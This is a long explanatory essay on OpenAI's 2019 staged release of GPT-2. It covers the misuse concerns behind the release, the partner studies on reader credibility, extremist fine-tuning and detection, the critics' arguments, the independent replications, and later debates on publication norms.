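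OpenAI's choice of what to withhold also fits that concern. It kept back the full model, which a spammer would want, but published the paper, which could help a rival laboratory. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid speeding up AI development, it would have had more reason to hide the discovery that a larger model trained on more data could do so many new things. OpenAI noted that nobody could control research of this kind without slowing AI progress as a whole.

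OpenAI knew that some researchers could build their own copy and publish it, but thought that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give people more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It compared the problem to long-running debates among biologists and computer security researchers about publishing dangerous findings, and promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months.

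In its February announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote about "malicious applications" but did not use the word "dangerous". The examples it gave were far milder than the catastrophes that Bostrom and Alexander feared. Many people still remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release, and The Verge described it that way in the headline of *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019), which appeared when the full model came out in November. The article itself said more accurately that OpenAI had held the model back for fear that people would use it to spread fake news, spam and disinformation.

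The phrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model because people might use it to do harm. But it presents a precaution OpenAI was unsure about as a firm judgement. It also makes the November release look like an admission of error, when OpenAI had said from the start that it might be wrong to withhold the model.

### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI did not announce a schedule for releasing the larger models. In May, it said it would use staged release, publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 while watching for misuse, and would share the largest versions privately with partners studying the risks. In later reports, it described the February release as the first stage. OpenAI may already have had that plan in February, but readers of the original announcement could not have known it.

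Sources give two sets of parameter counts for the GPT-2 models. OpenAI first listed them as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion, and papers from that period, such as *Patent Claim Generation by Fine-Tuning OpenAI GPT-2* (2019), use those numbers. By August, OpenAI had corrected the smaller three to 124, 355 and 774 million, and it explained in a note published with the code that the original counts "were wrong due to an error". The models had not changed. OpenAI's August post lists the largest at 1,558 million, which is still usually rounded to 1.5 billion. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the corrected counts and calls the four models Small, Medium, Large and XL.

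| Release in 2019 | Parameters | First reported as | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Samples of text from all four models, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on social effects and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
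| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

In May, OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model was riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, because it was harder to get coherent text from it than from the full model. It also believed that many groups could already train an equally good model. This second reason concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. If a spammer can get an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one protects few people.

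The case for the August release was more mixed. OpenAI reported that readers found GPT-2's text almost as convincing as real journalism and that programs could not detect it reliably enough. It said the first finding made it more cautious about releasing language models. But it had seen little sign of misuse, and people were using the smaller models for harmless purposes such as correcting grammar and completing code. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind.

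OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). By then other developers had published larger language models, so the delay was no longer keeping text generators of that size from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

OpenAI released GPT-2's weights, but the full training data have never been public, according to the model card for Microsoft's *gpt2-medium*, a copy of the 355-million-parameter model that Microsoft offers to its customers. OpenAI published only a portion of the data and a list of the most common sources.

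### Who studied the larger models

OpenAI gave four institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University examined how readers judged the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this kind of selective sharing in 2018.

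*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the evidence and summarised OpenAI's contract with its partners. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. OpenAI could forbid publication, but only on safety grounds.

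That restriction matters because OpenAI was using the partners' results to judge its own release. *Release Strategies* came mostly from OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI had chosen who got access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed that a neutral board choose who receives a model early, partly because outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Nothing in the GPT-2 studies suggests that OpenAI suppressed anything, and the Middlebury findings were unflattering.

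OpenAI recognised that sharing a model before its release also creates a risk of leaks. GPT-2's weights apparently stayed private until OpenAI published them. By contrast, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how someone leaked the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, 12 days after the company first let people use it through a hosted service.

### Whether readers believed the text

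In the summer of 2019, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. They discarded stories with obvious mistakes and kept the most convincing because they wanted to imitate a propagandist with enough time to choose good material, according to the methods appendix to their paper *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). For each of three model sizes, about 500 people read either the real article or a synthetic one.

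About 66 per cent of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. The two larger models scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real article's score. In August OpenAI had quoted figures from one group of readers, 72 per cent for GPT-2 and 83 per cent for the *Times*.

These results show what GPT-2 could do with a person's help, but not how often it wrote something convincing by itself, because readers never saw the failures. The synthetic stories also began with one or two sentences of real journalism, which may have made the rest more believable.

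Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second survey, which they reported in October 2019. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model. A program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter, but nobody selected the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a score between 1 and 10.

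The 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. If the totals were converted to these scores in the simplest way, by subtracting 2, readers gave the full model just under 3 out of 4 on the average question. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers. The full model also received slightly more perfect scores, 19 against 14.

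OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. But it had already released the 774-million-parameter model in August, before the October survey was finished. The larger improvement, 0.65 points compared with 0.19, came with that earlier release. A weakness of judging each stage against the one before is that each release can look like a small addition, even if nobody would have accepted the whole increase at once.

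Readers often overlooked mistakes. Some noticed errors or missing sources but still trusted a story because it seemed plausible. One reader, however, objected that the story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several thought they were reading fake news, but none wrote that the author might be a machine.

Both surveys used one article about a distant country, so readers could check little of it from their own knowledge. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found that people were largely unable to tell synthetic stories from human ones, but that reading them did little to change views on policy. This makes a single fake article seem less powerful, but a propagandist might expect more from thousands of them, or might only want to drown out other voices. The paper discloses that the research depended on early access under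 a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked for OpenAI.

### Extremist text and detection

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie wanted to know whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned the model, training it further on smaller sets of texts, to make four versions, one each for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. They then generated about 50 passages with each version.

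The passages mostly kept to the intended ideology. The researchers compared the characteristic words in each set and used a program to sort the passages by topic, and the four ideologies formed clear groups. Some passages lapsed, including one from the white supremacist model that argued for the opposite side for several lines.

The Middlebury study showed that someone with the model and some technical skill could misuse it. It did not test whether the generated text would persuade or recruit anybody. The researchers planned to ask experts and ordinary readers to tell real extremist writing from fake, but had not yet done so. Similar vocabulary is only a rough sign that a text would work as propaganda, and extremists already have plenty of their own writing to copy. The researchers thought the main danger was volume, since a group could use such a model to flood the comments under videos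 and posts.

The volume of synthetic text would matter less if websites could recognise it automatically. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, compared how often words and pairs of words occurred. Half the passages it was tested on were real, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The detector correctly classified 88 per cent of passages when the rest came from the smallest model, but only 74 per cent when they came from the full one. Those figures rose to 97 and 93 per cent when GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step.

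A forger can choose these settings too, but has to decide, to some extent, between fooling readers and fooling software. Solaiman and colleagues cited an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others in which restricting the model to its most likely words made the text harder for people to recognise as synthetic but easier for programs to recognise.

By November OpenAI had made a better detector by adapting RoBERTa, a language model built to analyse text. It identified the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy. It was less accurate on short passages, reaching 90 per cent only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

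Even 95 per cent accuracy is too low for a large website. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million posts are synthetic, and that the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of both synthetic and human posts. It will catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 human posts, so about five out of six flagged posts will have been written by people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about nine out of ten flagged posts will be synthetic. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system might need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent.

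Fine-tuning made detection even harder. The Middlebury team tried Grover, a detector from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and it missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so its flags were still useful when counted across many posts. If a detector wrongly flags one human post in a thousand, 15 flags among a thousand posts from one network are good evidence that somebody is using a language model, even if the detector misses hundreds of other machine-written posts.

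Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely largely on signs other than the text itself, such as how many accounts share an internet address or how quickly someone posts. Sites already used these signs against human spammers. A propagandist with GPT-2 would still need accounts that looked genuine, so cheaper text would remove only part of a campaign's cost.

### What the absence of misuse could show

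In November OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and organised hatred, and had consulted security experts and officials. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, particularly for spam and phishing, and a few who announced plans to do it, but no malicious code and no sign that anyone had carried out such a plan. OpenAI thought press coverage of the model had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

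This is reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but much weaker evidence about criminal organisations and intelligence services. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and were also the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say what for.

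To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that amateurs are misusing the model and the same chance that a skilled group is. If she would notice misuse by amateurs 80 per cent of the time but misuse by a skilled group only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers her estimate to about 8 per cent for amateurs and about 26 per cent for the skilled group.

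The finding was also of little use for judging the original decision to withhold the full model, because it covered only the smaller versions. Those were all the public had until November, and the largest of them, with 774 million parameters, had been available for no more than about three months. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text became more reliable and coherent. If spammers needed the quality of the full model, their use of weaker ones would give little warning of what they would do with it.

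Above all, nobody could compare 2019 with a year in which OpenAI had published everything in February. The low level of misuse could mean either that the full model was dangerous and withholding it worked, or that the model was never much use to criminals. But it did help OpenAI judge in November whether the smaller releases had gone badly enough to justify waiting longer.

OpenAI had also wanted to buy time. Detectors improved between May and November, and the partners finished studies that did not exist in February. But OpenAI had published samples from all four models in May, so other researchers could work on detection without the weights. Nobody knows how much more they would have achieved with the weights. OpenAI had hoped the public would become more sceptical of what it read, but none of the studies measured whether this happened, and in the October survey many readers still explained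 away inaccuracies in the stories.

The kind of misuse OpenAI described appeared years later. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a study of DC Weekly, a website in a Russian propaganda campaign that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more and covered nearly twice as wide a range of topics, without becoming less credible to readers. This supports OpenAI's concern that AI could make propaganda easier to produce, but the site used a more capable model than GPT-2, so the study does not show that releasing the full GPT-2 in February 2019 would have caused similar harm.

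## How researchers and safety writers judged the GPT-2 decision

OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment. CSET, a Georgetown University centre for technology and security, later recalled that many machine-learning researchers criticised the decision, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. The critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, making its results hard to check, favouring rich laboratories, and holding back something that others could easily rebuild. Its defenders mostly conceded that somebody would rebuild GPT-2, but they thought a delay was still useful, or that researchers needed practice before more dangerous models arrived.

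### The charge of publicity-seeking

OpenAI showed GPT-2 to a few journalists before announcing it, and some of them wrote alarming stories. In a blog post, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". He asked whether OpenAI was right to withhold its code and data, and why any of this was news. Other researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld the model to get such headlines. One complained on Twitter that reporters had learned of the work before other scientists did.

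Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, took the charge of hype seriously in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He agreed that OpenAI cared about public recognition, had sought press coverage and probably gained donations from it. He admitted that outsiders could not know its main motive, but he knew many of the people involved and found it easy to believe that they cared about the effects of their work. Even if the main motive was greed or hype, he thought the issues OpenAI had raised deserved serious discussion.

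Later interviews suggest that OpenAI had several motives. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, quotes a senior member of OpenAI who remembered colleagues saying that the model should not be released before the American elections of November 2018. The elections were three months before the announcement, so some staff were worried well before the decision could bring any publicity. The same person said that withholding GPT-2 was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to depart from the usual practice. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar model, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did. The people interviewed were defending their own decision, but they are unlikely to have invented the wish to shape public debate, since it partly confirms what their critics suspected.

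Shevlane also explains why OpenAI could hardly have avoided the charge. A new and powerful ability that earns a laboratory scientific credit can also make its model risky, so warning about the model also means praising it. University researchers already resented how well companies marketed their own papers.

The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without a detailed analysis while refusing access to the academics who could have supplied one. It did not judge whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, conceded part of the objection in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that the team had not run enough experiments to justify each misuse it named. For example, it had tested fake news stories on readers but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation.

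### Whether GPT-2 was new enough to withhold

Many specialists thought GPT-2 was a small step. One noted on Twitter that its perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 0.8 lower than the previous record, and joked, "So it's dangerous now." Another wrote in a blog post, which Shevlane quotes, that withholding the model made sense only if OpenAI's technology differed from everyone else's, but that the GPT-2 paper described mainstream research.

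Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that the size of GPT-2's advance depends on the test. GPT-2 lowered the record perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.3 to 17.48, less than 5 per cent. On LAMBADA, which tests the ability to follow a long passage, it cut the record perplexity by more than 90 per cent. That ability matters more to a propagandist who wants a coherent article. Even the WikiText result was better than it looked, because the previous record-holder had trained specifically on WikiText and GPT-2 had not, although between 2 and 9 per cent of the WikiText data overlapped with GPT-2's training data.

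Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he agreed that there was no real leap in the algorithm, but argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that it can be done. People in his field had warned about fake text for some time, but few others paid attention until OpenAI demonstrated it.

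This is a good reply to the specialists, but it also makes withholding the weights look less useful. If a demonstration is the most important step, OpenAI took that step when it published the paper and the samples, because a competent group then knew what to build and roughly how.

### Whether people would learn to doubt what they read

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued for GPT-2's release in the magazine's open letter *OpenAI* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as fake video. He argued that governments have to restrict access to uranium because knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout. Deception, however, works best on people who do not suspect it. Stalin could deceive people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew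 that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made this easy enough for high-school students, but it did society little harm because everyone knew about it.

Zhang expected people to become just as sceptical about text. He thought open release would help, because applications that anyone can try reach many people who never read a research blog. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be wise, but if OpenAI thought GPT-2 needed one, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

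Zelikman was less worried about single fake articles than about astroturfing, which means faking popular support. Somebody had already flooded the American government with false comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Those comments were recognizable as fake because their wording was almost the same, but GPT-2 could write any number of short comments that all differed.

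He also asked how people would adapt. Websites could verify every user, but this would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, but this would cut them off from other views and make public forums useless. Sites could require longer posts, which GPT-2 wrote less well, but a better model would soon write those well too.

Zelikman's reply is convincing about comments. Someone who knows that half the comments on a page may be fake still cannot tell which half, and ignoring them all means ignoring real people. Zhang's argument also supports publicising what the model can do, which OpenAI had done, more strongly than it supports publishing the weights. But people may have learned less from the publicity than either side hoped. In a survey Kreps and McCain ran after the announcement, several readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

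### Poorer researchers and independent checks

Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, called OpenAI's approach counterproductive. She told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that it hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, and did little to stop malicious people from building their own copy of the model.

Howard's cost estimate shows how both halves of her complaint could be true. The first GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, and Howard assumed that better methods would roughly cancel out the extra training it needed, which gives 80 chips for a month. Renting a server with eight chips cost about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $53,000, and trial and error might double that. A developer could instead buy eight chips for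 about $20,000 and train for ten months. Most students could not afford either option, but a government easily could.

The cost of training kept out amateur spammers and honest students, but not the foreign powers Howard feared most. He thought the most likely serious misuse was one of them expanding its propaganda. The only practical defence he could see was for many people to use the same tools to detect and answer it, and withholding the model made that harder.

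Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI told VentureBeat that the lab was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm, and that it was considering access for vetted researchers. Zelikman wanted something similar, with contracts that limited non-profit institutions to well-defined research. Such limited access would meet Anandkumar's objection only if enough people got it, and by August OpenAI had named just four partner institutions. Zelikman quotes Nick Cammarata, also of OpenAI, as saying it made him sad to think of the tinkerers who could have built new applications or companies on GPT-2, though he still thought OpenAI had acted responsibly.

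Zhang added that science depends on checking results. He wrote that people would believe OpenAI because of its reputation, but that it had earned this reputation by publishing earlier work. He also wrote that less honest groups could use the same excuse to hide weak results. Lowe answered that OpenAI had released hundreds of unselected samples and stated how many attempts each hand-picked one had taken, which was more than many papers did. Readers could judge GPT-2's writing from these samples, but they could not test the full model with their own prompts.

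In his essay, Howard took no side on whether OpenAI should release GPT-2, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He did not want AI researchers to accept what computer security experts call a zero-day threat, a danger released before anyone has had time to prepare, and he thought withholding the model would gain at least a couple of months. He thought release would bring malicious use sooner, but that withholding would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

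### Grover and the defensive case for release

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI tried to show that publishing such models makes people safer. In April and May 2019 they built Grover, a model like GPT-2 but trained only on news. Grover writes articles to match details the user supplies, such as a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

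The team then adapted Grover into a detector. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) reported that it correctly classified 92 per cent of articles as human or machine-written when Grover had written the fakes. The best other detectors reached 73 per cent, and guessing would have scored 50. The team concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own fakes, and that developers should therefore release strong generators. The result makes some sense, because a detector built from the generator has already learned which words the generator is likely to produce.

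However, the detectors had trained on examples of Grover's articles, and a defender may not have examples from a new generator when it appears. An accuracy of 92 per cent is also too low for a large website where fakes are rare, because most of the articles the detector flagged would be genuine. Grover also missed most of the text from the Middlebury researchers' adapted versions of GPT-2. OpenAI's own detector did well on GPT-2's text even though it was based on RoBERTa, which was not built to generate text, so a good detector need not come from the generator.

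Zellers told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because researchers who could not study a model would be unable to respond when an adversary built a better one. Shevlane asked why handing out 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world more dangerous if publishing the generator Grover and its detector made it safer. Zellers replied that he would give the guns to researchers, not to everyone. His reply supports letting researchers study a generator and publishing its detector, which could be done without letting everyone download the generator.

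The Grover team's first release roughly followed this approach. In May the team published the smaller generators, detectors of every size and the training code, and gave the largest generator to researchers who asked by email. The screening was weak, since Zellers mostly searched for the applicant's name on Google. It was also unclear whether an attacker could recover the generator from the public detector, which was adapted from it. Zellers conceded that detectors were not a complete solution, because websites have to use them and readers have to care about the result.

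### The copies by Leahy and by Gokaslan and Cohen

Critics had predicted from the start that somebody would copy GPT-2. An assistant professor at New York University thought one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two. The first well-known attempt took nearly four months and failed, though for a week almost everyone thought it had succeeded.

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had worked on it for about 200 hours and spent between 600 and 800 euros of his own money. Google had also given him free computing, which he valued at about $43,000, under a programme for researchers. He had nearly given up for lack of suitable machines when Google's staff offered him more powerful ones. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had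 published was "basically 80% of what you need".

Leahy distrusted authority and at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He argued that people might learn from GPT-2 to handle misinformation better. He was wary of relying on detectors, because a reader who depends on one is just trusting a machine instead of his own judgement.

A week after the announcement, he said he would keep the model private. He also published a short *Addendum* about its quality, which he had checked with OpenAI's help. Lower perplexity is better:

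| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

On LAMBADA the copy did worse than 99, the record GPT-2 had broken. Leahy thought it was probably less dangerous than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. In his first evaluation he had let training and test data mix and used measures he did not fully understand. He believed the faults in his training setup were easy to fix, and Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right except the amount of data. Leahy's attempt shows that copying GPT-2 took more than the paper, the published code and enough chips. But he was a student who had never trained this kind of model, and he came fairly close during his vacation, so the remaining obstacles were unlikely to last.

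In August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being hard to replicate, and that they wanted others to be able to build on theirs. Their model's perplexity was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2's and better than the 774-million-parameter version's.

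The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google to train ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. If each cost about the same, the best one took around $50,000, close to Howard's estimate. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. The main barrier was therefore finding the money or a sponsor, and Google had reasons to sponsor this work. Code written for Google's chips worked poorly on Nvidia's, so every copy of GPT-2 trained on Google's chips advertised its cloud service. After the attention Leahy had received, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

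Withholding GPT-2 encouraged some of the copying. The Brown students originally wanted to study the model, and Zellers's team built Grover after OpenAI offered it only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version. Leahy was attracted by the mystery. Clark suspected in 2024 that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove it wrong. That may be true, but nobody would have needed a copy if they could have downloaded the original. The extra copies are evidence of resentment, but they do not show that withholding GPT-2 made similar models available sooner than an open release would have.

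Other laboratories with the skill to build such a model made different choices in 2019:

| Developer | Parameters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not larger than OpenAI's public models | Waited for OpenAI before releasing anything bigger |
| Facebook and Harvard | 1.4 billion | Kept the weights private |
| Nvidia | 8.3 billion | Published the training code but not the weights |
| Salesforce | 1.6 billion | Published the weights in September |

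AI21, an Israeli company, also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk of fake news. Users of Salesforce's model, CTRL, could ask for text in the style of a forum about conspiracy theories. This weakened an earlier argument by the critics that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to a criminal.

Salesforce's researchers thought laboratories were the wrong place to control misuse, partly because other people can change a model so cheaply. They estimated that GPT-2 had cost $250,000 to train, well above other estimates, while adapting the language model BERT to a new task cost about $3. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that such figures support the opposite conclusion, because if training is expensive and adapting is cheap, the laboratory that pays for the training can influence later uses only before it publishes the weights. This argument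 is the stronger one as long as few people can afford the training.

Shevlane judged the staged release a partial success. About four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model similar to the full GPT-2, which was longer than the NYU professor had predicted. OpenAI achieved this delay partly because several companies cooperated voluntarily.

### A rehearsal for more dangerous models

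Leahy changed his mind about publishing after two conversations in which he heard different arguments for caution. Clark and two of GPT-2's developers, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, spoke to him for about an hour. Clark described how people might misuse the model and mentioned Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish.

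Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Text that makes babble easier to produce seemed a small problem to Shlegeris beside the far more powerful systems he expected later. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Someone will eventually build an AI that is truly dangerous.
2. Its developers will need time to test it before release.
3. They will find it harder to take that time if other researchers mock or overtake anyone who delays.
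4. Researchers should therefore get used to respecting one another's delays now, even when the worry turns out to be wrong.

Leahy found this persuasive at once. He did not want to become the well-known first person to break the norm. He wrote that researchers should not have to fear ridicule for delaying a release, or they would end up in a race to the bottom on safety. This is close to the race that Bostrom feared, but with researchers competing for professional reputation rather than control over superintelligence.

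Zelikman had made much the same case in February, calling GPT-2 a "good toy example" with real but limited consequences. CSET reported that policy specialists valued the effort to develop norms even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Lowe wanted researchers to agree on a safety checklist, perhaps at a conference workshop, and asked for a better place to argue than Twitter. TWIML had already hosted one such discussion in February, a live panel of OpenAI staff and critics, including Anandkumar, titled *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI’s New Language Model*.

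The case for treating the decision as a rehearsal does not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was, but people may stop listening if the dangers they hear about keep failing to appear. One AI researcher compared exaggerated claims about AI to credit-card debt that the whole field would have to repay in lost trust. Shlegeris and Zhang both expected the decision to set a precedent. Shlegeris hoped it would be a good one, while Zhang feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end the habit of sharing that had helped the field progress so quickly.

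Safety writers on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years, disagreed about what Leahy's reversal showed. A member of the site's staff collected the documents in a post that shares the title of Leahy's own, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. The staff member was delighted that Leahy had explained himself in 11,000 words and invited objections before acting, and thought this was how to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". Bostrom had used that term for situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. The person who most overestimates the step's benefits is then likely to take it, even if all the others hold back.

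A more cynical commenter pointed out that Leahy had described his own motives largely in terms of emotion and status, and that he changed course after respected people took him seriously. The commenter argued that the same arguments in an abusive post on 4chan, an anonymous forum, might have made him publish out of spite. The commenter added that Leahy's copy had turned out not to work well, so announcing a principled decision was less embarrassing than releasing a failure. The staff member answered that the call with OpenAI, the best-known organisation involved, had not changed Leahy's decision, and that Leahy's reasons were good.

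A commenter thought that emailing OpenAI privately would have been more cooperative than the public ultimatum. The staff member doubted that a private talk would have settled anything, because OpenAI had failed to persuade Leahy and because Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public post. If so, Leahy heard the argument that changed his mind only because he had been open about his plans.

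If the commenter's cynical explanation is even partly true, the norm depends at least in part on friendly calls from prominent people. Such calls may work for one student who invites them, but they offer little protection against someone who does not announce a release in advance. Gokaslan and Cohen never discussed their release with OpenAI's policy team.

By 2024 Clark doubted much of his own side's case. In *Import AI 375* he wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with far better models, much later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining what an evil version of itself would do, because few groups had that much skill and misuse spread mainly once chatbots and similar products made the technology easy to use. OpenAI had also failed to foresee the use he considered most disruptive, which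 was people filling the internet with poor writing to earn money.

Clark was also struck by how fast the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen, from a cautious estimate of $100,000 in 2019 to no more than $500 in 2024. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gave an even lower figure of about $20. The falling cost is a strong argument against trying to keep a model of GPT-2's quality secret indefinitely, but Shlegeris had asked for less than that. A developer who needs six months to test a dangerous system can still benefit if other researchers wait six months, however cheap the system becomes afterwards.

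## Publication rules and controlled access after GPT-2

OpenAI and its critics both borrowed ideas from computer security to argue about GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' term for warning a software company about a flaw before making it public. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped copy the model, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI had waited several. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that either side could rely on the comparison. Their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examines when publishing research makes misuse more likely and when it makes people safer.

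### What decides whether publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, leaving out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth. A result that failed their test might therefore still be worth publishing.

How much an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether he would have discovered the knowledge himself or got it from another attacker anyway, and on whether he can use it. Some papers are hard to understand, and some methods take a lot of money or extra expertise to apply. An attacker may also benefit from research meant for defenders, for example by studying a detection program to learn how to evade it.

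Defenders likewise gain little if they already know what a publication contains or can't use it. They also need enough people working on a defence, and that defence must be effective and affordable to distribute to everyone at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe inferred that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Who falls in that zone depends on whether a paper or a model's weights are published. The invented figures below show the chance that three kinds of attacker could produce convincing synthetic text within a year.

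| Attacker | Nothing published | Paper only | Paper and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur spammer | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Commercial propaganda firm | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Intelligence agency | 70% | 90% | 95% |

The paper helps the firm and the agency but not the spammer. Adding the weights raises the spammer's and the firm's chances by 60 percentage points each, but the agency's by only 5. On these numbers, OpenAI's choice to publish the GPT-2 paper and withhold the weights would have hindered ordinary criminals but hardly hindered foreign governments, the group Howard feared most.

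Researchers often say that holding back their work is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories can build a model and each assumes that another will release it, all ten may release it even though they would all have preferred to wait. But a single laboratory cannot make others follow this rule, as OpenAI found when Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2.

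### Why AI might be harder to patch

Publishing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret offers less protection.

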